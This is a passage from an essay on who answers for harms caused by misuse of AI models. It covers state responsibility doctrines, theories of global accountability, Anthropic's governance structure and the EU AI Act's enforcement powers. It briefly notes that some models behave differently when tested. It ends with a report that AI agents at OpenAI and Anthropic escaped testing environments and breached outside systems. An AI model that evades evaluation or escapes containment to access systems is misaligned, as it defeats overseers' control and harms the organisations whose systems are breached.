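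Under one of the article's two exceptions, a state loses the defence if the situation is due to its own conduct, alone or in combination with other factors. The Commission's commentary softens this for a state that acted in good faith and contributed only in ways that look mistaken in hindsight, but not for a state that was neglectful. If M had ignored warnings about its hospitals' software for ten years, it could hardly claim force majeure.

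A state also loses the defence if it assumed the risk of the situation. According to the commentary, it must have accepted that risk unequivocally and towards those to whom it owes the obligation. M's citizens therefore probably could not rely on the general promise to keep people safe that every government makes. A campaign slogan about safe hospitals would not be enough, but a law guaranteeing emergency care "whatever the cause of the interruption" might be.

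Under Article 27, a state whose plea succeeds must still comply again once the obstacle has gone, and it may have to compensate for material loss, a question the article leaves open. The law thus separates excuse from repair, much as Miller does.

### Due diligence

M will seldom need to plead force majeure, because most duties to protect people are duties of due diligence. These require a state to take the measures reasonably available to it, so a court assesses the state's conduct rather than whether the harm occurred.

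The classic case is *Corfu Channel* (1949). In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice concluded that Albania must have known about the mines, because it kept a close watch on the channel and nobody could have laid a minefield there unnoticed. The court did not find that Albania had laid the mines, and it refused to assume that Albania knew about them merely because they were in its waters. But Albania should have warned approaching ships, and it did nothing. The court held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

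Albania later had to pay Britain about £844,000. Nollkaemper (2016) points out in *Political Economy and the Responsibility of States* that two parties had apparently caused the harm, but the court assigned all the responsibility and all the compensation to Albania, the one that was before it.

Knowledge was decisive in *Corfu Channel*, but the same court said more about capacity in its *Bosnian Genocide* judgment (2007). Bosnian Serb forces had murdered more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995. The judges did not attribute the genocide to Serbia, because they found that the forces were neither completely dependent on Serbia nor under its effective control. But they held that Serbia had broken its own duty to prevent genocide, which required it to use "all means reasonably available" from the moment it knew, or should have known, of a serious risk.

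That duty demands more of a state that has more capacity to influence the people who might commit the crime. The court said this capacity depends partly on the state's distance from the events and the strength of its political and other links to those people. Serbia had close political, military and financial ties to the Bosnian Serb leaders, and it had not shown that it did anything to stop them. A state on another continent with no such ties would have owed much less.

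The judges also refused to let a state defend itself by proving that its best efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might succeed even if none could alone. In the case of the company that would accept outside testing only if M and 20 other countries refused to buy from it, a government that never tried could not, on this reasoning, excuse itself by saying it would have failed alone. However, the court was interpreting the Genocide Convention and expressly declined to lay down a rule for every duty of prevention.

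The court ordered no compensation from Serbia because Bosnia had not shown with enough certainty that Serbia could have averted the killings. A state can therefore breach its duty to prevent a harm without having to pay for it.

It is hard to prove that a state failed to do what it could, because the state knows much better than its accusers what it could have done. Varga studied governments that had lost control of part of their territory, such as Moldova in the breakaway region of Transdniestria. Such governments must still protect the people there, but only as far as their means allow. Only one case against Moldova over the region succeeded, brought by the prisoner Ilie Ilaşcu and others, and Varga attributes this to unusually good evidence. The history of the peace talks and Ilaşcu's release showed that Moldova had a measure available and that it could work.

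Varga suggests shifting part of the burden of proof to a state that knew about the danger and did nothing. If the state had no useful measure available, a court should ask whether it looked for one diligently. Varga also warns against token efforts. Moldova keeps opening criminal investigations into abuses in Transdniestria that are unlikely to achieve anything, apparently in part to show the European Court of Human Rights that it has made an effort. A ministry in M that sent hospitals a yearly email about passwords would deserve the same suspicion.

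### "Our share is too small"

On climate change, governments vary the plea by saying that what they do control makes no difference. Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, discusses several common responses, including that nothing can be done about global warming given how fast China is building power stations. He thinks such responses deserve a serious answer, and three courts have since given one.

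In *Urgenda* (2019), an environmental foundation asked the Dutch courts to order the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions faster. The Netherlands produces roughly half a percent of the world's emissions. The Dutch Supreme Court held that the European Convention on Human Rights requires each country to do its part against dangerous climate change. It also held that no reduction is negligible, because every tonne uses up some of what the world can still safely emit.

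The judges based the Dutch share on a broad scientific and diplomatic consensus that developed countries should cut emissions by 25 to 40% from 1990 levels by 2020. The government had planned a 30% cut until 2011, then lowered its target to 20% without adequately explaining why the lower target was responsible. The court upheld an order to cut emissions by at least 25%.

In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of older Swiss women told the European Court of Human Rights that Switzerland was doing too little to protect them from heatwaves and other effects of climate change. The court rejected the "drop in the ocean" argument, which holds that a single state can do too little about climate change to be held responsible for it. Switzerland could be held responsible if it had failed to take reasonable measures that could have had a "real prospect of altering the outcome or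 mitigating the harm". The association did not have to prove that those measures would have prevented the harm.

The court then examined whether Switzerland had set a timetable for reaching carbon neutrality and intermediate targets, whether it could show that it was meeting those targets, and whether it kept them up to date. It left the choice of means largely to Switzerland. It found a violation by 16 votes to one, partly because Switzerland had not set a carbon budget or equivalent limit on its emissions and had missed an earlier target.

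The International Court of Justice reached a similar position on the defence in its advisory opinion of July 2025, which is authoritative but not binding. It held that customary law requires states to use all the means at their disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that this standard is stringent but varies with a state's capabilities. The duty includes regulating private companies. A state that fails to regulate them with due diligence is responsible for that failure, even if the companies' emissions are not attributable to it.

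When many states contributed to the harm, an injured state can still hold each of them responsible, since science can estimate each one's share. Compensation is again harder to obtain, because it requires a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and the damage, which a court would have to establish case by case.

### What due diligence requires of M and of H

M's duty is mainly to its patients, under its own law and any human rights treaties it has joined. It can't plausibly say that it did not foresee an attack, because criminals have been attacking hospitals for years. M met the standard if it used the updates, backups and emergency drills available to it, even though the attackers got through and caused the shutdown. If it did not use them, it breached its duty, even if the attackers would have shut some hospitals anyway.

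The "real prospect" test could make M answerable for more than blame would. Suppose, as before, that a rule against buying from careless developers would have cut the yearly risk of an attack from 10% to 8%. On the simplest reading of those figures, the rule would have prevented one attack in five. That is too few to show that the rule would have prevented this attack, so M would probably not owe compensation if a court demanded the kind of certainty required in the *Bosnian Genocide* case. But a judge could reasonably call one in five a real prospect, and M would then have to explain why it had no such rule.

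A state with stronger means of influencing an outcome has more to explain. For example, the EU's AI Act gives it powers over AI developers that a small country lacks. Whether a state must also work to acquire new means is a separate question.

H, by contrast, owes M's patients little under human rights law, which mostly protects people within a state's own jurisdiction. On the day it decided *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European court also dismissed a case that six young people in Portugal had brought against 32 other countries over their emissions. It held that a state's control over a source of harm does not bring everyone abroad whom the harm affects within its jurisdiction. If H has a duty, it is to M as a state.

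But H can influence the company much more than M or anyone else can. It can require tests, inspect them and delay a release. Its knowledge would be crucial. If the company's tests had shown that the model could break into hospital networks, and H's officials had read the results and done nothing, H would look rather like Albania. If H had required careful tests and they had failed to reveal the danger, it would have a good defence. The case is harder to judge if H never asked for any tests. H might say that it knew nothing, and M would answer that H should have known.

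H can also point out that the company did not attack anyone and that the harm also depended on the choices of criminals in T. *Corfu Channel* fits T more closely than H if T knew about the group. H could add that the group would have found another model, which might save H from paying compensation. M may also have nowhere to bring its claim, because the International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if the states involved have consented, and neither the United States nor China accepts its compulsory jurisdiction.

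### From cyberattacks to AI models, and the limits of the climate comparison

Much of the legal scholarship closest to the hospital case is about cyberattacks, where states disagree over whether due diligence is binding. A UN group of government experts included a version of the *Corfu Channel* rule in its voluntary norms in 2015. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by a group of experts under Michael Schmitt of how international law applies to cyber operations, treats the rule as binding but interprets it narrowly. Under this interpretation, a state must act against a harmful operation using its territory once it knows of it, but need not take general precautions against attacks nobody has yet planned. T would therefore have to stop the group, but H would have no duty to test a model before its release.

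In "Cyber Due Diligence", Coco and Dias (2021) argue more broadly that a patchwork of existing duties already requires states to take reasonable steps to prevent, stop and redress various online harms, whatever lawyers call the overall principle. The patchwork includes human rights duties, which would support the claims of M's patients against M.

Boutin (2023), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, addresses AI directly, but only its military uses. Boutin argues that a state can be responsible before anyone uses a system if it fails to ensure that the system complies with international law while developing or acquiring it. The argument does not automatically apply to H, because an army has much more control over a targeting system it buys than H has over a company's general-purpose model. But it suggests that lawyers can examine what H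 did without waiting for the attack. They could also ask what M checked when it bought AI systems for its own hospitals.

The reasoning in the climate cases depends on the fact that the Netherlands and Switzerland emit greenhouse gases from their own territory. This limits the cases' value as precedents for M, although they also deal with a worldwide danger and governments that say they can't stop it. Miller defends the principle that polluters should pay on the ground that we are agents who make an impact on our surroundings and should be responsible for that impact. M has made no comparable impact, because it did not train the model, release it or host the company that did.

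Emissions also differ from AI risk in that they add up, so a small cut by the Netherlands reduces the total slightly. A single dangerous AI model released by one company may be enough to cause the harm, and if M trains no models, it has nothing to cut. M's purchases help pay for the company's work, which gives it a small part in the problem, but withdrawing them might change nothing unless other buyers did the same.

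The comparison works better for H, where the company trains its models. H's government can regulate the company, much as the International Court of Justice expects states to regulate companies that emit greenhouse gases. The comparison also works for climate adaptation, which means preparing for damage that is already on its way. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European court said that states must take adaptation measures as well as cut emissions. A country with no emissions would still have to protect its people from heatwaves, just as M still has to protect its hospitals.

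The Dutch judges could order a cut of 25% because scientists and governments had largely agreed on what developed countries needed to do. Even in H's case, a court would have no comparable figure for how much testing a model needs or how much risk a host state may allow, so it would have to decide what H's share was before ordering H to "do its part".

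## The case for moving accountability to whoever holds control

Suppose M reopens its hospitals within days, publishes an honest account of the attack and dismisses the officials who ignored warnings. These steps do not change how the company in H tests its next model or what H requires before release. If that model is as easy to misuse as the last one, M's citizens may soon question the same ministers about another decision the ministers did not make.

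A third position therefore holds that if the power to prevent a harm has passed from M to somebody else, accountability for that harm should pass too. In the hospital case, it would pass to the company, which chooses the model's safeguards, and to the government of H, which decides what the company may release. It could also pass to an international body if states ever gave one power over AI.

### Lafont's accountability gap

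The philosopher Cristina Lafont (2010), in *Accountability and Global Governance*, makes a detailed case for a position of this kind. She writes about trade and finance, and criticizes what she calls the "state-centric" conception of human rights, which the political theorist Charles Beitz defends. On this conception, as in Miller's account, the duty to protect people's rights falls first on their own state. Outsiders have a role only when that state fails, and even then they may pressure or help it but don't take over its job.

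The problem arises when the threat comes from a rule that the state did not make. Suppose international patent rules make medicines so expensive that a poor country cannot supply them. Other countries will not punish its government for something it can't help, and they may send aid, but aid doesn't change the rules. The state has a human rights duty it cannot fulfil, and the organisation that could change the rules has no human rights duty to do so. Lafont calls this an "accountability gap".

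Lafont's *Global Governance and Human Rights* (2012) describes a real case. In March 2010 Bill Clinton told a US Senate committee that he had made a mistake as president by pushing for deep cuts in Haiti's tariffs on American rice. The cuts may have helped farmers in Arkansas, he said, but Haiti lost the capacity to grow rice for its own people. Under the state-centric conception, it is hard to find anyone who failed in a duty. Clinton represented Americans and had advanced their interests. The World Trade Organization (WTO), whose free trade principles the cuts followed, had no duty to protect Haitians' right to food. Haiti's officials did have that duty, but Lafont thinks Haitians would have suffered even more if their government had refused to cut the tariffs.

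Beitz partly answers this by accepting that a failure to protect rights in one country can give outsiders a reason to change their own policies. Lafont replies that having a reason to act is not the same as having a duty to act. Beitz himself says such a failure will not generally require outsiders to act, so nobody can hold them accountable if they do nothing.

Lafont's own solution relies on a distinction human rights lawyers draw between respecting a right and fulfilling it. Fulfilling a right to health care means building hospitals and paying doctors, and she agrees that this should remain mainly the state's job. Respecting the right means not contributing to its violation, and she thinks this duty binds everyone, including companies and international organisations. The WTO would therefore have to check that its trade rules don't prevent countries from running clinics, though it wouldn't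 have to run clinics itself.

Respecting a right can require more than not interfering. A company can avoid contributing to abuses in a country by leaving it, but the WTO's job is to make rules, so it always has to choose one rule over another. A frontier developer is in a similar position once it decides to release a model, because it must choose a level of safeguards, even if it chooses none. If we extend Lafont's reasoning to the company in H, it owes M's patients reasonable care that its model will not help criminals shut down a hospital service, though it does not owe them the service itself.

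The philosopher Thomas Nagel raised a difficulty for any such proposal. He argued that officials who represent a state abroad answer to its citizens, so they cannot also be responsible for everyone else's interests unless there is a world state. Lafont thinks this is a false choice. In a federal country, legislators from one region promote its interests, but they may not violate the constitutional rights of people in other regions. Similarly, H's ministers could promote its AI industry as hard as they like, as long as they did not permit releases that would foreseeably help criminals attack hospitals abroad.

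Lafont admits that an abstract duty achieves little until someone turns it into specific, binding rules. One of her models is the World Bank's Inspection Panel, founded in 1993. Private people who believe the Bank harmed them by breaking its own policies can complain directly to the panel, regardless of their government's position. A similar panel for AI would let M's patients complain about the company without H's permission.

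### The state-centred reply

The philosopher Julio Montero accepts much of this but denies that it requires a new conception of human rights. In *Is the state-centric conception of human rights suitable for a globalized world?* (Montero, 2013), he argues that the state-centric conception, properly interpreted, is compatible with giving global institutions the obligations Lafont wants.

In *Derechos humanos* (2013), Montero interprets human rights as claims that people have against their own political community, or against anyone else who holds similar authority over them, such as a guerrilla group or an occupying army. On his view, everyone else has a second-order responsibility to get those authorities to respect people's rights. Companies and rich countries may also owe foreigners direct help, but Montero would usually call that a duty of rescue, a humanitarian duty or a duty of international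 justice.

By this test the company in H probably has no human rights duties to M's patients, because it does not govern them. It could still have an ordinary moral duty not to help criminals hurt them, and that duty would require the same safeguards as the one Lafont proposes. What we call the duty still affects how it is enforced, because human rights have courts and monitoring bodies, however weak, whereas a humanitarian duty often depends on the conscience of whoever owes it. Montero shows that someone can accept the state-centric conception without concluding that powerful outsiders owe nothing. But neither philosopher's theory gives M's patients a way to hold the company accountable, which would require establishing who is entitled to demand an answer and how they could enforce the demand.

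### Who counts as affected?

One popular view is that decision-makers should answer to everyone their decisions affect. Philosophers call this the all-affected principle, and the political theorist David Held called his version the "principle of inclusiveness". Lafont reads Held as sometimes requiring that affected people have a say in the decision, which would give M's patients something like a vote on the model's release. She defends only the weaker requirement that decision-makers take those people's interests and rights into account.

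The principle seems fair, and it explains why it feels wrong that M's citizens count for nothing in H. The main difficulty is that nobody can settle who is affected until the decision is made. When the company chose to release its model, M's patients had no special claim to be consulted, because the group in T had not yet chosen its target. If the company had withheld the model, those patients would not have been its victims. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which could mean giving nearly everyone in the world a say in nearly everything.

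Within a country, the people subject to a law are easy to identify. Grant and Keohane point out that there is no comparable global public. Few people identify with the world as a whole, and no legal institution defines who would belong to such a public. Decisions also interact, and MacDonald (2018) observes in *Accountability in Global Economic Governance* that it is particularly hard to keep track of people indirectly affected by the decisions of several bodies. She suggests that accountability arrangements should let people challenge and revise the list of those entitled to use them.

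The difficulty is much worse for the strong form of the principle than for the weak one, because a vote has to come before the decision, when nobody knows who the victims will be. Accountability comes afterwards, when M can list the hospitals that closed. The World Bank's panel works roughly this way, since people who have suffered harm can come forward. The company would still need to know in advance the standard it had to meet, but it could owe the same standard to everyone without knowing who would later complain.

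### Two models and seven mechanisms

Grant and Keohane offer two models of who is entitled to hold the powerful to account. The participation model gives this right to the people affected by the actions of the powerful, while the delegation model gives it to the people who entrusted them with power. A national election satisfies both, because voters choose a government and then live under its laws. In international affairs, the two groups differ. The World Bank is accountable to the US Treasury under the delegation model and to poor people in borrowing countries under the participation model, and they may want very different things.

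The delegation model has two variants. An agent is supposed to do what those who appointed it want, as an employee does. A trustee is supposed to use its own judgement to serve the purpose it was given power for, and may defy those who appointed it, as a judge sometimes must.

Investors funded the company in H, and H gave it legal existence, but M's patients never delegated anything to it. Their claim therefore depends entirely on the participation model. The table applies Grant and Keohane's seven mechanisms to a frontier developer.

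| Mechanism | How it would work on a frontier developer | Can people outside the host state use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Managers discipline or dismiss staff, such as an engineer who skipped a safety test | No |
| Supervisory | The host government inspects the developer and restricts what it does | Not directly, though their own government may have authority over a local branch |
| Fiscal | Major funders demand reports and threaten to stop paying | Only if they or their government provide a large share of the money |
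| Legal | Courts order the developer to pay damages or change its conduct | Sometimes, if a court has jurisdiction and the law gives them a claim |
| Market | Customers leave, and investors sell or demand better terms | Yes, in proportion to what they spend or invest |
| Peer | Other developers stop cooperating with it | Hardly, unless they work for an organisation that developers respect |
| Public reputational | Journalists and campaigners damage its good name | Yes |

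People in M can reliably use only the market and the company's reputation to hold it accountable, which is close to what Grant and Keohane conclude about firms in general. In the late 1990s, campaigners used such pressure to make Nike answer for conditions in its contractors' factories, although it had not necessarily broken any law. But Nike sold shoes to the public under a famous name, and Grant and Keohane think that more anonymous firms feel much less pressure. A developer that sells mainly to other businesses might be hard to embarrass. M's patients may not be its customers, and if they aren't, they can't boycott it.

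Reputational damage can also fall on the wrong party. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to dump its Brent Spar oil installation at sea, claiming that it contained 5,000 tons of oil. The campaign was very costly for Shell, and Greenpeace later admitted it had greatly overestimated the amount. If newspapers blamed the company in H for an attack in which the criminals had used a rival's model, the company could suffer for months before investigators cleared it.

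Campaigners can act for people who lack the information or money to act themselves. MacDonald calls such campaigners proxies, and Hirschmann (2018), in *Guarding the Guards*, calls the role of such third parties in holding international organisations to account "pluralist accountability". A hospital charity, for example, could investigate the company on behalf of M's patients. MacDonald worries that nobody may have authorised a proxy, and that its interests can differ from those of the people it claims to represent.

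### Whom Anthropic answers to

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, shows how little of this accountability a company's own constitution provides. Its filing to go public on 26 October 2026 sets out who controls it. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company has five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale. Each share on sale carries one vote, but seven people, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, hold 50.1% of the voting power through a company that owns one special share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Public shareholders cannot outvote them even if they all agree. The seven are co-founders, but *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mann, also a co-founder, is outside the group.

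The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board, limits the seven founders' control. Lichtenberg reports that its trustees are not allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly, which should make them less interested in the share price. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although it can be amended.

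In Grant and Keohane's terms, ordinary investors provide money without getting the control that usually comes with it, and the trust resembles the trustee variant of delegation. This could be good for M's patients, because Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect stockholders to object when a firm profits at outsiders' expense, and a board that need not obey investors can more easily delay a profitable release. Popular AI (2026) makes a similar point about protecting long-term research from demands for quick returns in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, but adds that the structure concentrates authority in a small group. The founders and trustees can protect foreigners but are not required to.

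The law goes a little further. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that commits itself to a public purpose as well as to profit. Delaware, where it is incorporated, requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. This looks like the all-affected principle in its weak form. But the affected people cannot sue if the directors fail to do this. Only shareholders can, and only if they own enough stock, although at a listed company $2 million worth may be enough. The directors would therefore have to consider the interests of a patient in M, but the patient could not enforce that duty, whereas M's state pension fund could if it bought enough shares.

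Investors also have influence that does not depend on votes. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report that the filing shows $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. A company with commitments on that scale needs to keep its customers and lenders. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) describes the pressure for profit as a test of the company's founding commitment.

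Formal control can fail in a crisis, as it did at OpenAI in November 2023. Chesterman's *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) recounts how the company's non-profit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days as a new board took over. Anthropic's trust can elect directors, but it may find it just as hard to stop executives whom staff and investors support. Even if its trustees resist that pressure, they are not accountable to anyone in M.

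### What host states still control

If companies' own arrangements give foreigners so little, the government of H might seem a better place to put accountability. The company may decide what to release, but its host state has power over the company. Chesterman gives American examples of this power. The United States restricts exports of the advanced chips that developers need. In January 2025 it also adopted controls on the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of certain advanced models, though the next administration declined to enforce them. A host government can also order a shutdown, as the United States did in June 2026.

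China has gone further against its technology companies. According to *Silicon Sovereigns*, a purge between 2020 and 2023 cut their value by trillions of dollars and split Alibaba into six. *Silicon Sovereigns* also suggests that states could one day take over the most powerful AI companies, and cites the East India Company as a precedent. The company once controlled half of global trade and had its own army. After the Indian Rebellion of 1857, Britain dissolved it, took over its territories and replaced its directors with a minister who answered to Parliament.

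Britain did what the third position recommends when it made its government answerable for power that the East India Company, a private company, had held. But the responsible minister answered to a Parliament that Indians had no part in electing. Moving accountability from a company to its host state helps foreigners only if that state has some reason to listen to them.

H may have reasons not to restrain its developers. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, argue that states and technology companies can strengthen as well as weaken each other, and a government whose influence abroad depends on its developers will hesitate to restrain them. When H does examine a model, it may keep the results secret. Chesterman notes that in mid-2026 the American arrangement for examining frontier models before release was voluntary and its benchmarking process was classified. Such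 an arrangement might make M's hospitals safer, but it would not show M's citizens whether it had.

### Answerable to the wrong people

Critics of the third position can therefore say that control has moved to people who already answer to others. The company answers to its owners, and H's ministers answer to H's voters. Grant and Keohane warn that even democratic states treat non-citizens unfairly, and that the elections that make a government responsive to its own citizens can work against people abroad. If voters in H want cheap, powerful AI quickly, more democracy in H could mean less testing. Lafont agrees that making delegates more accountable to their own citizens would only make the problem worse, so she wants a separate duty that limits what any government may do for its own people.

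Somebody still has to enforce such a duty. Grant and Keohane observe that people who want to hold the powerful to account need power themselves, and that the strongest states face little from abroad except criticism and loss of reputation. The WTO is the main exception they find, because powerful states agreed to let it judge them. An international AI body with similar authority would give M a place to complain, but according to Chesterman, states had neither the will nor the money for anything so ambitious when they discussed AI at the UN in 2024.

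Trying to hold a developer to account could also be risky for a small country. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* raises the possibility that technology firms could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute. If M's hospitals use the company's model to read scans, M's health minister will hesitate to demand the company's test results.

These objections show that the third position is hard to carry out, not that it is wrong. It would be odd to say that the company owes M's patients no answer just because it is powerful enough to refuse one. But moving accountability away from M is dangerous, because it would replace a duty that voters can enforce with one that nobody can.

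### Letting the home government off

If accountability moved entirely to the company and H, M's citizens would lose the power to vote out their own ministers and gain only the right to write to a company abroad. M's ministers might welcome the change. MacDonald reports that when many bodies share authority, responsibility becomes unclear and blame is easy to avoid. M could blame H, H could blame the company, and the company could blame the criminals in T.

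Defenders can reply that accountability is not a fixed quantity, so the company can answer for more without M answering for less. Lafont's proposal can be read this way. She says explicitly that states should keep the primary responsibility for their own people's rights, and she argues against the idea that only states have such duties.

Dividing accountability by decision is more useful. The company should answer for the safeguards it chose, and H for the conditions it set on the release. M had no part in either decision, so it has no accountability for them that could be moved to others, but it still answers for the security of its own hospitals.

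M would also take on the new job of representing its patients, who can't easily investigate a company abroad, hire lawyers in H or threaten to take their business elsewhere. Their government is the obvious proxy because it can attempt all three and, unlike a charity, has a mandate from voters that it can lose. M's citizens could hold their ministers to account if those ministers never asked the company for its test results or joined other countries in demanding them, even though they didn't decide to release the model.

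## What a regulator can do to a developer based in another country

Suppose M's health minister writes to the company in H, asks for its test results and gets no reply. M can't enforce its laws in H, so it has to control something the company wants, usually access to customers in M.

M's regulatory reach is what its regulator can make a developer do in practice, as distinct from what its law says. Reach depends on what the regulator demands as well as on the size of M's market. A company might write a report to keep its customers in M, but it probably wouldn't retrain a model. The EU has more reach than any other non-host jurisdiction, so its powers are a good guide to what is possible.

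### Whom the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and include today's frontier models. These rules apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They apply regardless of where the company trained the model or whether customers pay for it. A foreign provider must generally also appoint a representative inside the EU whom the regulator can contact.

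The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, though a provider can argue that its model is an exception. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

The EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models, require changes and impose fines since 2 August 2026. Under *Article 88* of the Act, only the Commission can enforce these rules, and it does so through its AI Office. National authorities can ask it to act.

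This arrangement stops a company from playing 27 national regulators off against each other, but it leaves a lot of work to one office. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

### Information requests

Requesting documents is the easiest step a regulator can take, and answering is usually easy for the company too. A request to a company abroad works if ignoring it would hurt the company more than answering. In the EU, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*).

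The regulator also has to know what to ask, and the Commission can draw on a scientific panel of independent experts for this. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that a simple majority of the panel can issue an alert about a model, after which the Commission may request documents, evaluate the model or ask for changes.

A company can refuse a regulator's request for information by denying that the law applies to it. In January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the companies behind the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek what personal data they collected. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not cover them. The Garante called the answer completely insufficient and ordered them to stop processing Italians' data.

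A company with offices in the EU can also fail to comply with a regulator's requests. The law firm Sorainen (2026) reports that, in the Commission's preliminary view, the online marketplace Temu failed to comply with several requests in an investigation under the EU's rules on foreign subsidies. The Commission had also carried out an unannounced inspection in Ireland in that case.

Even a full answer may not help much, because the company knows far more about its model than the regulator does. M's health minister might receive 300 pages of test results and have nobody on staff who can tell whether the company ran the right tests.

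### Evaluating the model

A regulator that doubts a company's answers can test its model. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission may demand access for this purpose, including to the model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the company gives its own employees, and it can require the company to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. It can also appoint outside experts, after considering whether they have had contracts with the company or its competitors in at least the previous 12 months.

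On paper this is far more than most governments can demand. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, has strong technical staff but no statutory mandate. Schwab and colleagues note that it tests the models companies choose to submit, and it cannot compel them to change a model because of what it finds.

A company can still refuse access and risk the fine. H could also forbid the company to give its weights to a foreign government, perhaps on national security grounds, and the company would then have to break one state's law or the other's. If the evaluation goes ahead, its results may soon be out of date because developers update their models often. The results may also not show how the model behaves in ordinary use, since some models behave differently when their input looks like a test.

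M would find an evaluation much harder than an information request. It would need specialists, computing power and a reason for the company to cooperate. It could rely on another government's findings, but only if that government was willing to share them.

### Required changes

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may ask a provider to comply with certain duties, to reduce a systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. A provider that refuses a measure risks a fine.

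Such an order works best when both sides can tell whether the company has obeyed it. An order to publish a summary of training data is easy to check, but an order to make a model "safe enough" is not, and most governments have not said what that would mean. Most of the legal provisions on testing that Schwab and colleagues examined name a kind of test without saying what result would count as a failure. Only two documents, the EU's code of practice and a British one, call for "human uplift" testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do. That is close to what M would want to know about the group in T.

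A regulator's order can also come too late if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. A company can update a model that runs on its own servers, but withdrawing an open-weight model does not retrieve the copies that people have already downloaded.

### Fines

The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models that intentionally or negligently broke the rules up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Using worldwide turnover matters for foreign companies because most of them could easily absorb a fine based on local sales.

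The procedure can take years. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Each step in an investigation, including a request for information, restarts that period, but the total cannot normally exceed ten years. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and steps to enforce payment restart that period too.

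Whether a regulator can collect a fine from a foreign company depends mostly on what the company has in the regulator's territory. The EU has often fined large American firms, and Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) cites penalties of €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta under the EU's digital competition rules. Both companies have subsidiaries and many customers in Europe, so although they can challenge a fine in the EU's courts, they can hardly ignore it.

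Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition database from photographs it collected online, could ignore its European fines. Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands imposed more than €95 million in fines and penalties on it. Clearview's chief legal officer called the Dutch decision unenforceable because the company had no office or customers in the EU. In October 2025, the privacy group noyb reported that European authorities had still found no way to enforce their fines and bans. American courts generally do not collect fines for foreign governments.

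The remaining option was to pursue the people who run the company. The Dutch authority said it would look into holding Clearview's directors personally responsible, and noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria. Executives who want to travel to Europe might take these steps seriously, but they are an indirect way to collect the fines.

### Blocking and exclusion from the market

When a company won't pay a fine or change its conduct, a regulator can try to keep its product out of the country. It can block the product, for example by ordering internet providers or app stores to cut off access, or exclude it by forbidding the company to offer it at all. Either order may lead a company that wants to keep its customers to comply without being fined.

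A national regulator can get a foreign developer to change its product, as Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, did with OpenAI in 2023. On 30 March the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there. The Garante then listed the changes it wanted. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after explaining more clearly how it used personal data, asking users in Italy to confirm their age, and giving people in Europe a form for objecting to the use of their data in training.

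Italy had some advantages that M lacks. It has almost 60 million people, and OpenAI knew that other European authorities could make similar demands under the same data protection law. The changes also required fairly little work, because OpenAI did not have to build a different model.

The Commission can also act quickly under its July 2026 regulation. It can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a *prima facie* finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight, and it can act before opening formal proceedings.

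If a regulator excludes a company, however, some people will get around the block with a virtual private network, software that makes them appear to be in another country. Those who comply will lose a tool they may depend on for work. If thousands of businesses in M had built their services on the company's model, M's ministers would come under pressure to lift a ban within days, and the company would know that.

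### The first test of the EU's powers

The Commission soon faced a hard case. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using software themselves) at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their testing environments. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

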